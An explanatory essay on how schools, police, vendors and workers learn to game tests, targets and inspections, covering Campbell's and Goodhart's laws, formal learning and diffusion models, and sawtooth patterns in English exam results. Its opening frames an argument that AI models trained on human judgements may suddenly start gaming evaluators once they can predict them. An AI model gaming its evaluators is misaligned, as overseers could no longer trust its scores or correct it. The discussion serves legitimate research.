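# How people inside organizations learn to game their evaluators, and whether trained AI models do the same

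## What gaming an evaluator means, and what gradual or sudden growth would look like

Gaming an evaluator means scoring well on a test, target or audit without doing what the people behind it wanted done. A school can do this by learning which parts of a syllabus its exam leaves out. In December 2011 the *Daily Telegraph* published undercover reporters' recordings of seminars run by exam boards, the organizations that write and mark school exams in England and Wales. Teachers at the seminars paid up to £230 to hear which parts of a syllabus to concentrate on and which they could ignore, according to The Independent's *Examiners caught tipping off teachers to help students pass*. BBC News' *'Exam tips to teachers': Michael Gove orders inquiry* quotes a history examiner who said that one compulsory question "goes through a cycle" and then gave the subjects for the coming exam. A school that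 acts on such advice can drop a topic, spend the time on those that will come up, and get better grades that overstate how much history its pupils know.

The *evaluator* is the person, test, target or audit whose verdict brings a reward or a penalty, which here is the exam. The teacher and the school are *insiders*, people or organizations that can learn how the evaluator works because it judges them repeatedly. The *measure* is the number or verdict that stands in for the real goal. Russell Hobby, then general secretary of the National Association of Head Teachers, told BBC News that exam passes were "only ever a proxy for a great education". *Gaming* is raising the measure by means that do not serve the goal. The reward need not be money. In *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, the testing scholar Daniel Koretz (2015) notes that the first empirical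 study to identify inflated test scores, published in 1991, took place in a district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced none of the tangible sanctions that later became common.

Gaming can build up slowly, as insiders get to know an evaluator, or spread all at once, when somebody finds a way to do it. The difference matters for a dispute about artificial intelligence. Developers train AI models partly on human judgements of their output, and according to the *threshold argument* this works until a model can predict its evaluators, then suddenly fails. Human organizations provide the longest record of agents getting to know their evaluators.

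### From narrow preparation to falsification

Teachers may respond to a high-stakes test as its advocates hope, by spending more time on instruction, working harder or finding better ways to teach. The mildest form of gaming is what Koretz calls reallocation, a shift of effort toward the material that the test emphasizes. Suppose a syllabus has ten equally important topics and the exam only ever covers six. A class that has mastered half of each topic would score 50 percent on both the exam and the whole syllabus. The teacher then moves hours from the four untested topics to the six tested ones. Mastery of the six rises to 80 percent, and mastery of the other four falls to 20. The exam score has risen by 30 points, but mastery of the syllabus has risen by only 6, to 56 percent. The 24-point difference is *score inflation*, a rise in test scores larger than the rise in mastery of the subject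 that the test samples.

The pupils in that example really do know the six topics, so no single answer is misleading. The error comes from reading the total score as a measure of all ten. Koretz describes this by giving each element of performance two weights. The test weight is how sensitive the score is to that element, and the inference weight is how much the element matters to the conclusion people want to draw. Scores inflate when teachers focus on elements with high test weight and neglect those that matter to the conclusion but count for little on the test.

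Coaching, as he uses the word, focuses on features of the test that have little to do with the subject, such as question formats or the details of scoring rubrics. Exam questions on Pythagoras's theorem often use whole-number triangles such as 3:4:5, and one preparation book for the Massachusetts tests suggested memorizing the common ones. A pupil who does so can get the question right without understanding the theorem, so the score is misleading even about that one topic.

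In selective reporting, insiders choose what gets counted. The American psychologist Donald Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, described police departments under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solve. Officers left complaints unrecorded, or delayed recording them until they had solved the crime. Similarly, insiders can choose whom to serve. When employment offices rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the easiest cases. Blazar and Pollard (2017), in *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction*, report that some researchers worry schools similarly concentrate on "bubble" students, those just below a pass mark. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, list this triage, coaching and cheating among the unintended consequences of school accountability.

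In the most extreme form of gaming, insiders falsify the record itself. Campbell thought President Nixon's crackdown on crime, for example, mainly affected the crime statistics, because police left some crimes unrecorded and moved others into less serious categories.

Observers disagree about where along this range legitimate adaptation ends. In Texarkana, private contractors taught underachieving children and were paid according to each child's gain in test scores. They turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test, and argued in their defence that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal. Campbell wrote that most people found this scandalous, but that the debate over tutoring pupils on similar items from other tests was still going on. According to Reading Rockets, the assessment expert W. James Popham draws the line between "curriculum teaching", which covers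 the whole body of knowledge that the questions sample, and "item-teaching". In Nonpartisan Education Review's *Teaching to the test*, a sceptic asks how responsible teachers could avoid tested material if the test covers the standards thoroughly. *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) gives a partial answer, which is that matching a test to the standards is worth doing but does not by itself protect against score inflation.

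Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, had to draw this line in practice. Its *Awarding Organisation Seminars for Teachers* (2011) allows seminar leaders to explain what an examiner looks for and use past papers to show it, but not to signal "any narrowing of the depth or breadth of the subject". WJEC, the Welsh exam board, said its examiners had kept within the rules and that the information was freely available on its website. The most usable criterion is probably the one behind most studies of score inflation, that a real gain should also show up on a different test of the same subject, though someone still has to define the subject.

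### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Campbell drew two general claims from examples like these. He called them laws, and together they are now usually known as *Campbell's law*. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" it should monitor. Clearance rates illustrate both claims. They become inaccurate when officers fail to record complaints. Their use also distorts justice when a burglar caught in the act gets a lighter sentence for confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, many of which the burglar may never have committed, according to the researcher Campbell relied on.

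Campbell called the evidence for the laws "predominantly anecdotal". He at first offered them only for the United States, then argued from the literature on Soviet factories that the problem may be universal. The closest he came to a controlled comparison was in Chicago, where people distrusted the vote count but trusted the census, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while census figures had until recently decided very little.

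*Goodhart's law* has a different origin, in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. In a recollection that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "throwaway line" based on limited observation.

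Campbell was writing about people who distort a number because it decides something they care about, whereas Goodhart was talking about a correlation, which can fail without anyone distorting anything. A question-and-answer text from Lancaster University gives the example of policy-makers who restrict the sale of wedding rings to slow population growth. Couples marry without rings or have children without marrying, so ring sales no longer track births, though nobody has gamed the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, accordingly treat Goodhart's law as covering several distinct failures. The best-known version, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in 1997, blurs the difference: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

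Neither Campbell nor Goodhart said how fast corruption sets in. Campbell's "the more" ties corruption to how much a measure is used, which is consistent with a decline over decades or within a single school year. Goodhart's "collapse" is weak evidence of a sudden change, because he used the word in an offhand remark. The breakdown in his own case took up to five years, and an oil shock occurred partway through.

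Some less famous statements do mention time. E. F. Lindquist, an important figure in early standardized testing, warned in 1951, in a passage Koretz quotes, that "widespread and continued use of a test" would weaken the link between its scores and the learning they stand for. Scholars of government use the term *performance paradox* for a weak correlation between performance and its indicators. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (Van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) discussed it when states were spending more than ever on performance measurement. ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, attributes the paradox to indicators' tendency to "run down over time". One cause it lists is "perverse learning", in which organizations learn what the indicators cover and use this to manipulate their assessments. Another is positive learning, in which everyone becomes so good that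 the indicator no longer separates the good from the bad. A measure can therefore become less useful without any gaming, so its decline is weak evidence of gaming unless one can rule out positive learning.

These passages tend to describe gradual growth, but they give no measurements to support that timing. An article titled *Campbell's Law* argues more broadly that remedies are hard to design without a theory of why the law works, and that it is still unclear whether such corruption happens most of the time or only sometimes.

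### Knowledge, conduct and share

Lindquist's "continued" and "widespread" describe different processes. A teacher can learn more about a test the longer it is used, and has more colleagues to copy from the more widely it is used. To ask whether gaming grows gradually or suddenly, we therefore have to specify what is growing: what one insider knows, what that insider does, or the share of insiders who do it.

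An insider's knowledge of an evaluator can grow gradually or suddenly. Exam boards publish past papers, so a teacher can look for topics that haven't come up recently. Suppose a topic would appear one year in three if examiners chose at random. A three-year absence means little, because it would happen by chance about 30 percent of the time. For six years the figure is 9 percent, and for ten it is under 2 percent. *Familiarity*, the knowledge an insider gains from being judged repeatedly, grows gradually in this way with each paper. A seminar can teach the same teacher the whole cycle of topics in an afternoon. The teacher leaves with a *method*, a specific way of gaming that one insider can describe and another can copy.

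Behavior can change at a different rate from knowledge. A teacher may suspect more strongly each year that a topic won't be on the exam, but keep teaching it because the consequences would be serious if it did come up, then drop it altogether one September. Another teacher may learn the exam's cycle in a day, but cut only a lesson or two on the neglected topic each year.

A method's *adoption curve* shows the share of insiders who use it over time. This curve can't always be inferred from average scores. Suppose there are a hundred schools like the one with ten topics, and each can gain thirty points by neglecting the four that never come up. If five schools a year make the switch, each in a single step, the average score rises by 1.5 points a year for twenty years. If all hundred schools instead shift their hours a little every year and gain 1.5 points each, the average rises in the same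 way. A researcher who has only the average cannot tell whether the schools changed suddenly or gradually, but records of individual schools would show which. A jump in the average is also ambiguous. Every school may have independently reached the same level of understanding in the same year, but it seems more likely that they all heard from the same source.

### Onset and discovery

People usually date gaming from its exposure, but it may have grown for years before that. There had been signs of concern about exams before the seminar stories ran on 8 and 9 December 2011, though the stories and the suspension of three examiners by exam boards made the failure look sudden. FE Week headlined an article *Shady examiners and suspicious seminars are nothing new*. Ofqual's *Predictability studies report* (2008) followed frequent comments from reviewers of exam standards that predictable papers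 might be distorting their findings. In November 2011, Ofqual announced a review of textbooks and training materials, including seminars. None of this shows when examiners began to give topics away. Ofqual's spot checks had found seminars well run "in our presence, but that is not surprising".

The scandal is also a poor basis for estimating what share of insiders took part. The paper chose which seminars its reporters would attend using information from teachers and others. The reporters went to thirteen, in a year when the boards ran nearly 4,000 courses and events for teachers, and recorded about 52 hours of audio. Most of the material Ofqual had reviewed by 21 December showed no unacceptable practice. Ofqual had found one compromised exam, an information technology unit that about 450 candidates were due to sit.

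Whether gaming is discovered depends on who is looking for it. An outside evaluator caught the Texarkana contractors, and a teachers' union acted as watchdog in a later experiment of the same kind in Seattle, which is why Campbell wanted researchers to study how corruption gets uncovered. Officials who set a target may prefer not to look because, as Goodhart observed in *Goodhart's law*, they also want to claim success. They may hold back from acting when they notice manipulation. Sometimes gaming is exposed only when a new test replaces the old one and results suddenly fall, which is the start of what researchers call the sawtooth pattern.

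Even then, the cause can remain unclear. Between 2007 and 2009, New York's state tests made students who had not learned much look as though they had, according to Chalkbeat's *Looking for the culprits behind tests' dropping standards*. The state education department commissioned an analysis, and Koretz, its lead author, named two possible causes: score inflation and a technical scoring error involving an obscure state law.

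## Formal models of how insiders learn to game

Test scores like New York's do not show what teachers knew about the test or when they began to act on it. In a formal model, the researcher must assume how an insider learns and what the insider gains and loses by gaming, then calculate when gaming would start. The result shows which assumptions make gaming grow gradually and which make it jump, but it is not evidence that any real school or firm behaved that way.

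In the models below, each insider starts gaming in a single step. The models differ in what leads to that step, which may be repeated inspections, trying out a shortcut or following other insiders.

### Learning from inspections

Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it reproduces. Street vendors sold it anyway, and in 2015 the government began to inspect their stalls more regularly. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) model a vendor who decides each period whether to sell hake openly, sell it from a hidden stock, or not sell it.

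Let v be her gain from selling, c the cost of hiding the fish, and Ω the fine, which is much larger than v. If an inspector comes while she is selling openly, she always pays the fine. If she has hidden the fish, she escapes with probability g(Y), where Y is the number of visits she has had so far. Each visit improves her chances, for example because she notices that inspectors rarely open the coolers at the back of the stall. If b is her estimate of the chance of a visit, her expected payoffs are:

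- v − Ωb from selling openly
- v − c − Ωb(1 − g(Y)) from selling hidden fish
- 0 from not selling

Hiding therefore saves her Ωb × g(Y) in expected fines. She would sell openly only if Ωb is below v, so hiding can never save such a seller more than v × g(Y). If that is less than c, she does better to sell openly or, when Ωb exceeds v, not to sell at all. So hiding can be worthwhile only if g(Y) exceeds c/v.

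The simulations use c = 0.1 and g(Y) = 0.7/(1 + exp(12 − 2Y)), a smooth S-shaped curve that levels off at 0.7. For a vendor with v = 1, hiding the fish can be worthwhile only if her chance of escape exceeds 0.1. That chance is about 0.01 after four visits, 0.08 after five and 0.35 after six, so she has no reason to hide the fish until after the sixth visit. Her behavior can change abruptly even if the curve isn't steep, because she either hides the fish or doesn't. If g rose by only 0.02 per visit, she would still cross the threshold at the sixth, when g went from 0.10 to 0.12.

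Even after crossing the line, she sells only if b, her estimate of the chance of a visit, is below (v − c)/(Ω(1 − g(Y))). With the simulated fine of 18, this limit is 7.7 percent after six visits and 13 percent after seven, and it never goes above 16.7 percent. The same visits that teach her to hide also raise b.

To see how these two effects interact, suppose she gives the simulated starting estimate of 5 percent as much weight as 100 periods of experience, and inspectors come every second period. The first visit raises her estimate to 5.9 percent, just above the 5.6 percent limit at which open selling breaks even, so she stops selling. After six visits she knows how to hide the fish, but her estimate is 9.8 percent, still above the limit of 7.7 percent. After the seventh visit her estimate is 10.5 percent, but the limit has risen to 13 percent, so she starts selling from the cooler. At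 the eighteenth visit her estimate passes 16.7 percent, the highest possible limit, and she stops for good. If she had given the starting estimate the weight of only 20 periods, she would have passed that limit after four visits and never have gamed. So in this model gradual learning can lead to gaming that starts abruptly, stops abruptly, or never happens.

More frequent inspections may therefore backfire for a while. The sixth visit comes after 12 periods on average if inspectors visit in half of the periods, and after 20 if they visit in 30 percent of them. In the simulations, frequent visits reduce sales faster at first, do worse than infrequent ones between about periods 12 and 24, and then do better again. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak tested this prediction in the Chilean markets and found that less frequent visits worked better during the one-month ban.

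Vendors can learn the inspection timetable as well as the search routine. Suppose they alternate between two markets and inspectors visit only one. In the simulations, vendors almost immediately stop selling in the inspected market, and the chance that they sell in the other rises towards certainty. Splitting visits evenly between the markets usually works better in the short run. In the long run, it works better only if there are enough inspectors to deter sales in both markets. With too few, it is better to concentrate on one market and give up the other.

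Abrupt steps by individuals can add up to a gradual curve, as with the hundred schools in the earlier example. If each vendor has a 50 percent chance of a visit in each period, 14 percent of them have had their sixth visit by period 8, 38 percent by period 10, 61 percent by period 12 and 79 percent by period 14.

The weakest assumption is probably that a vendor learns equally fast whatever she does. The paper defends this as somewhat realistic for fish markets, where a vendor can watch an inspector search her stall even when she has nothing to hide. But in many jobs, people find out what an evaluator misses only by trying to game the evaluation.

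### Learning by cutting corners

Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Learning to Game the System*, model a worker whose job consists of two tasks, both of which the firm wants him to do. The firm can't see his effort on either task, but it does see whether the job as a whole succeeded, and it has a performance measure. Any given measure is more sensitive to one of the tasks, called the critical task. At the start, neither the firm nor the worker knows which task that is.

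A worker who does both tasks always gets a good result. If he skips the critical task, the measure always comes out bad. If he skips the other task, there is a probability p that both the job and the measure come out well and the firm notices nothing.

Suppose p is 0.8. A worker who skips one of the two tasks at random has a 50 percent chance of keeping the critical one, so his overall chance of going undetected is 40 percent. If he goes undetected, he knows for certain which task he can skip, since skipping the other would have exposed him. He could not have learned this from honest work, and the firm does not know he has learned it. If he skips the same task next time, his chance of going undetected is 80 percent.

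Here, unlike in the fish market, the worker learns which task is critical all at once. This depends on the assumption that honest workers never get a bad reading. Li and colleagues also consider a noisy measure, which sometimes gives a bad reading even for a worker who does both tasks. The firm then can't dismiss people over a single bad reading, so a worker can learn from failed shortcuts too. Suppose a worker who does only the critical task gets a good reading 80 percent of the time. If he tries one task alone and the job succeeds but the reading is bad, the probability that he picked the critical task falls from 50 percent to about 17, so next time he tries the other one. With a noisy measure he may therefore work out which task is critical over several attempts, although he still learns it at once if he gets a good reading.

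In the basic version, the firm ends the relationship when it catches him taking a shortcut. His first shortcut therefore carries a 60 percent chance of losing the job, so it is worth taking only if he can use what he learns for long enough afterwards. The firm can shorten that time by replacing the measure, because he again has only a 50 percent chance of guessing which task is critical for the new one.

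### When to replace a measure

Replacing the measure costs money and affects output only through the worker's incentives, so the firm wants to do it as rarely as it can while still making shortcuts unattractive. Li and colleagues find that the best policy is to replace the measure at random, with the same probability at the end of every period.

Changing the measure on a fixed schedule makes gaming more tempting at some times than at others. If the firm changed it every fourth period, a worker who took a shortcut right after a change would have three more periods to exploit it, while one who waited until just before the next change would have none, so the temptation would be greatest when the measure was new. If the firm instead has a 25 percent chance of replacing the measure each period, a worker can also expect three more periods on average, but this is true whenever he starts, so he gains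 nothing by waiting for a better time.

The proof covers contracts in which the cost of replacement comes out of the worker's pay. If the firm had to deter a shortcut only in the first period, it would do best to concentrate replacements early, which pushes the worker's rewards into the future. A worker who cuts corners cares less about distant rewards, because the firm may catch him before he gets them. But this plan leaves later periods unprotected, and the same argument then applies to each of them. Only a constant probability of replacement deters shortcuts equally well in every period.

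The result holds only when the firm and the worker care a moderate amount about their future together and replacing a measure is cheap enough. If they care a lot, the threat of losing that future keeps the worker honest and the firm never needs to replace a measure. If they care too little, no policy works and they part ways. Where the policy applies, the worker never takes a shortcut, so the firm regularly throws out measures that nobody has gamed. Li and colleagues see a parallel in General Electric, which overhauled its evaluation system from time to time from the 1970s onwards without waiting for employees to game it. But the company did this to emphasize different goals, so the case is at most weak support for the theory.

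The advice changes if, in each period, the worker has some chance of finding out which task is critical even when he does both faithfully. Random replacement can no longer prevent him from learning, and it may discard a measure that is still working. When this is the main way that workers learn, the best policy is to keep the measure for a fixed time, as the probability that the worker has seen through it rises, and then replace it with certainty. The replacement should come slightly before keeping the old measure becomes as bad as starting again, because a worker who has begun to cut corners may fail at any time and end the relationship. Under this policy, some gaming still occurs late in the life of each measure.

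Li and colleagues derive this second result for a restricted class of simple contracts. When both kinds of learning matter at once, they have no general formula, but a computer can solve the problem case by case. They think the fixed term fits the US Department of Labor. The economists Courty and Marschke documented that the department changed its rules for job training centers only after the centers had found ways to game them.

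How an evaluator should change its tests therefore depends on how insiders learn about them. Teachers can study published past papers without neglecting their lessons, which argues for replacing an exam's format after a fixed time. A taxpayer may have to claim a false deduction to learn which ones auditors check, a situation closer to the one that favors random changes.

Sometimes the firm cannot replace its measure, because the output of the job is the only reliable one and production determines which task is critical. The firm can then announce the critical task and ask for that one alone. This gives up the value of the other task but removes the reason to experiment. For some levels of patience, the firm does best to make the announcement at a random time, with a constant probability each period. Performance drops after the announcement, so one of two identical firms may decline years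 before the other. A sudden fall in performance can therefore result from a policy that prevented gaming rather than from the start of gaming.

### Spread from one insider to another

The vendor and the worker both learn alone, but teachers at an exam seminar can learn a method they would never have discovered themselves from someone who has already found it.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied decisions that depend on how many other people have already made them. His main example is a riot, where the chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows. Each person has a *threshold*, the number or proportion of others who must join before that person will. The same reasoning could apply to schools that wait to drop part of a syllabus until enough other schools have.

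In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. There is one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The first person breaks a window, which is enough for the second, and those two are enough for the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced with someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins, and the riot ends with one rioter. Because the two crowds are almost identical, Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

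The riot in this example grows by exactly one person per round and takes 100 rounds to finish, although people often cite it to show how suddenly behavior can spread. The difference between the two outcomes is abrupt, but growth over time is abrupt only when many people have similar thresholds. Granovetter's general rule is that the share of people taking part in the next round equals the share whose thresholds are at or below the current level, or r(t + 1) = F[r(t)].

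He applied this to thresholds that follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 percent. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about 6 in 100, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Calculated round by round, participation at a standard deviation of 12 goes from 2 to 3 percent and stalls at about 4. At a standard deviation of 13, it runs 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 16, 23, 45 and 94 percent. An observer of the first seven rounds would see slow growth that might level off, but four rounds later nearly everyone has joined.

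Chance also matters. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, just over half will end up with one rioter or none, because they happen to include nobody with a threshold of 0 or nobody with a threshold of 1. Similarly, the schools in one district might all adopt a method while those in another ignore it, even though their teachers are equally scrupulous.

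Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, test this fragility by letting people make mistakes. In Granovetter's model, people join exactly when their threshold is met and otherwise wait forever. Macy and Evtushenko let them occasionally act too early or too late, with an average error rate of 3 percent. In groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical point, only a quarter of the error-free cascades reached nearly everyone. With errors, all of them did, within about 25 rounds, because somebody eventually joined early and bridged the gap. Groups of 1,000 took 10 rounds, while groups of 10 stayed unpredictable. Real insiders probably make at least this many errors, so one missing person may decide what happens in a single school staffroom but is unlikely to hold back a practice across a whole country.

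Threshold models assume that everyone knows how to riot and only needs company. A method of gaming also has to reach people who don't know it. The marketing scholar Frank Bass described a comparable process for new products in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). He assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many people have already bought, and his model gave good predictions of when sales peaked when he tested it on data for eleven durable goods. The marketing text *Product Adoption and Diffusion* gives the formula. The chance that someone who hasn't yet bought will do so now is p + (q/m)Y(t), where Y(t) is the number of previous buyers and m is the size of the market. The p stands for people who buy independently, and q for the pull of earlier buyers. (This Y has nothing to do with the vendor's visits.)

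We can use the formula to compare independent discovery with copying. In the first case, every school that isn't yet gaming its exam has a 10 percent chance each year of working out how. In the second, a school has only a 1 percent chance of working it out alone, but it can also copy schools that are already gaming. If F(t) is the share of schools gaming in year t, then in the second case F(t + 1) = F(t) + (p + qF(t))(1 − F(t)), with p = 0.01 and q = 1. In both cases a school switches completely in one step.

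| Year | Independent discovery: share gaming | Copying: share gaming | Copying: chance that a remaining school starts that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 19% | 3% | 2% |
| 3 | 27% | 7% | 4% |
| 4 | 34% | 14% | 8% |
| 5 | 41% | 27% | 15% |
| 6 | 47% | 48% | 28% |
| 7 | 52% | 73% | 49% |
| 8 | 57% | 93% | 74% |

Independent discovery is fastest at first and slows as fewer schools are left to make the discovery. Copying is barely visible for three years, then spreads to most schools over the next four. An inspector would find copying much the smaller problem in year three but could not tell the two apart in year six.

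Copying also strengthens the case for replacing a measure early, an effect that Li and colleagues' model can't show because it has only one worker. Suppose that each new exam makes the old gaming method useless, so the share of schools gaming returns to zero. If the exam changes every eight years, the average share is 36 percent with independent discovery and 33 percent with copying. If it changes every four years, the averages fall to 23 percent and 6 percent, respectively. The figures depend on the values chosen for p and q, but the reason for the difference is more general. Most of the gaming caused by copying comes late, so changing the exam before the steep part of the curve prevents nearly all of it.

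### Data that could tell the models apart

Researchers can look for signs of how a practice spread in the shape of its adoption curve. The economist H. Peyton Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, compares contagion, where people adopt something on contact with an adopter, with social influence, where they wait until enough others have adopted, and social learning, where they wait for evidence that it works. He shows that each leaves a "footprint" in how adoption speeds up, even if people differ in ways the researcher can't observe. But a version of the paper hosted by the Santa Fe Institute warns that this analysis is "certainly no substitute for having good micro-level data". Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, are more pessimistic. They find that the typical curve fits both social learning and a population whose members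 simply have different thresholds, so researchers need further information about the setting to tell the two apart.

Gaming is harder to count than the sales Bass studied, because insiders hide it. Dated records of individual insiders would show much more about how they learn than an adoption curve would. If insiders learn from inspections, those inspected more often should switch to gaming sooner. If they learn by cutting corners, the records should show traces of experiments, such as odd failures on one part of the job shortly before results become reliably good. If they copy, they should switch after contact with someone who already uses the method, whatever their own history with the evaluator.

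Newcomers make the two models easy to compare. A school that opens in year seven of the table has a 10 percent chance of gaming in its first year if schools discover gaming independently, the same as any school had at the start, and a 49 percent chance if they copy each other. A new fish vendor who learned only from inspections of her own stall would have to go through a series of them to learn to game, however many experienced vendors worked beside her.

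Evidence of copying has to show that schools were in contact, not just close together. Neighboring schools may switch in the same year because they use the same exam board or sent teachers to the same seminar. Such a seminar acts like a brief rise in p and can produce a jump without any copying. To rule this out, a researcher would want to know who spoke to whom, or find schools that shared an exam but had no contact.

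It is harder to separate people who hadn't heard of a method from people who had heard but held back. In *The Spread of Innovations through Social Learning* (2005), Young distinguishes buyers who adopt a product as soon as they hear of it from those who wait until others' experience convinces them. A third group, in Granovetter's sense, is already convinced but waits for enough others to adopt first. People in all three groups may start in the same year. To detect the delay, a researcher would need a record of when each insider first learned of the method, such as a seminar attendance list or a letter. The researcher would still have to find out whether the insider was waiting for evidence that the method worked or for more people to use it.

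Finally, a researcher can watch what happens after the evaluator changes the measure. If gaming depended on familiarity with the old measure, it should return only as insiders gain experience of the new one. If insiders were copying a method that no longer works, gaming should stay low until somebody finds another method, then rise fast. If the same schools are gaming again within a year, their method probably works on the new measure too.

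## Exam results before and after a change of test

Education authorities replace their exams every few years, so researchers have many chances to see what happens when an evaluator changes its measure. Results often fall with a new test, rise for a few years, then level off. A graph of results over several tests looks like the edge of a saw, so researchers call this the *sawtooth pattern*.

Koretz illustrates the likely cause with a vocabulary test, an example that Ofqual's *An investigation into the ‘Sawtooth Effect’ in GCSE and AS/A level assessments* (2016) borrows. No test can cover every word a pupil might know, so it samples a few, and people use the score to estimate the pupil's whole vocabulary. A teacher who drills those words can raise the score a great deal while adding very little to the pupil's vocabulary.

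Suppose that each year's pupils start out knowing 10,000 of the 20,000 words they are supposed to know. Test writers draw the 40 words on each test at random from the same private list of 200. In the first year there are no past papers, and the class scores about 50 percent. From then on, the teacher makes sure that pupils know every word in the past papers. The first paper contains a fifth of the list, so the next class scores about 60 percent. Later papers repeat some words, so each adds fewer new ones, and over the next four years scores rise to 68, 74, 80 and 84 percent. By then about 134 words from the list have appeared in past papers. Pupils would have known half of them anyway, so the 34-point rise reflects 67 extra words, less than 1 percent of their vocabulary. If the authority then buys a test with a different list, the score drops back to about 50 percent.

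According to Newton's *What is the Sawtooth Effect?*, American researchers described this pattern around 1990. A state would give pupils the same commercial test for several years, and its average score would rise against national norms. When the state switched to another publisher's test of the same subjects, the average would drop and then start to climb again.

Modern exams can be predictable even though they use new questions each year. Koretz summarizes a 2013 study he wrote with Holcombe and Jennings on mathematics tests in New York and Massachusetts. Over three years, New York's eighth-grade test covered only 58 percent of the state's standards, the official statements of what pupils should learn. A standard on the angles that parallel lines form came up six times in four years, while one on the different ways to represent numerical information never came up.

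The wording of questions can be predictable too. Four of the five questions that New York set on comparing numbers in scientific notation showed four numbers and asked for the largest. Pupils who didn't know what an exponent is could still answer these if a teacher told them to pick the number with the largest exponent and, in a tie, the one with the larger number in front.

Teachers do seem to use such regularities. Jennings and Bearak (2014), whose results Koretz also reports, found that scores rose more on questions about standards that had carried a lot of weight in earlier years. Test writers still have reasons to keep exams predictable. Reusing the form of an old question is cheap and makes results easier to compare from year to year, and unpredictable exams provoke protests from parents and teachers.

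### England after the reforms of 2010 and 2011

England introduced new AS and A levels in 2010 and most of its new GCSEs in 2011. Pupils usually take GCSEs at 16 and A levels at 18. Ofqual wanted to know how fast performance improved afterwards, but it could not measure this by counting grades, because exam boards had been setting them in a way that hid any improvement.

Exam boards set grade boundaries, the lowest marks that earn each grade, after pupils have taken the exam. Since 2010, boards in England have largely followed a policy called *comparable outcomes*. They use a year group's earlier test results to predict what share of pupils should get each grade, then set the boundaries to produce roughly those shares. The policy protects the first pupils to take a new exam from getting worse grades just because they were first. But suppose a quarter of candidates got an A last year with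 a boundary of 70 marks, and this year's candidates, who have the same earlier results, all score two marks higher. The board raises the boundary to 72, so a quarter of them get an A again and the grades don't show the improvement.

Ofqual therefore tracked the boundaries up to 2015 for over 1,100 AS and A-level units and over 450 GCSE units. Each unit is a single exam or piece of coursework. Researchers converted each boundary to a percentage of the available marks and averaged them. They also simulated a typical spread of marks to estimate how many more candidates would have reached each grade if the boundary had not moved from the year before. On average, the estimates changed by about 2 percent a year for the first three years and 0.5 percent a year after that.

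| Grade | 2010–11 | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS/A level, A | 1.31% | 2.87% | 1.45% | 0.40% | 1.17% |
| AS/A level, E | 0.36% | 0.65% | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.40% |
| GCSE, A | – | 2.88% | 1.48% | −0.02% | −0.77% |
| GCSE, C | – | 4.23% | 2.31% | −0.44% | −0.18% |
| GCSE, F | – | 0.97% | 0.47% | −0.08% | −0.17% |

The GCSE figures fit the sawtooth pattern best. The estimated share reaching a C rose by 4.2 percent, then 2.3 percent, then stopped rising. Every GCSE estimate after 2013 is slightly negative, so the later 0.5 percent is better read as the typical size of a change than as a continuing rise. A level results rose more slowly at first. Ofqual suggests that the harder courses took longer to get used to, or that teachers gave priority to the new GCSEs, for which schools are held more accountable.

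These are averages. The gains did not occur in every assessment or at the same rate, and the boundaries fell in some subjects. The averages also can't show whether any one school adapted suddenly or gradually.

It may also be misleading to say that adjustment takes three years. Until 2014 pupils could take many exams in January as well as in summer, so teachers saw more papers than a count of years suggests. Ofqual warns that later reforms, with one sitting a year, may take longer to adjust to. If teachers learn mostly from past papers, as the fish vendor in the model learned from visits, the number of papers should matter more than the number of years.

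The end of the January exams also makes the plateau harder to interpret, because it may have held performance down in 2014. Ofqual replies that GCSE grade boundaries did not start to rise again in 2015, when schools had had time to adjust, and that the rise in the A-grade boundary at A level had already slowed a year before the change. Schools may also have raised marks by choosing which exams to enter pupils for, a milder version of English schools' switch to easier qualifications.

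A simpler possibility is that the papers got easier, in which case boards would have raised the grade boundaries even if pupils were no better. To test this, Ofqual asked 24 senior examiners to judge old GCSE scripts in religious studies, history, mathematics and geography. The scripts came from three different years, and each had earned about the lowest mark for its grade. Researchers removed the marks and dates, then gave the examiners packs of three scripts to rank from best to worst, allowing for the difficulty of each paper. Each script appeared in 15 packs, and a statistical model turned the rankings into a quality score for each script.

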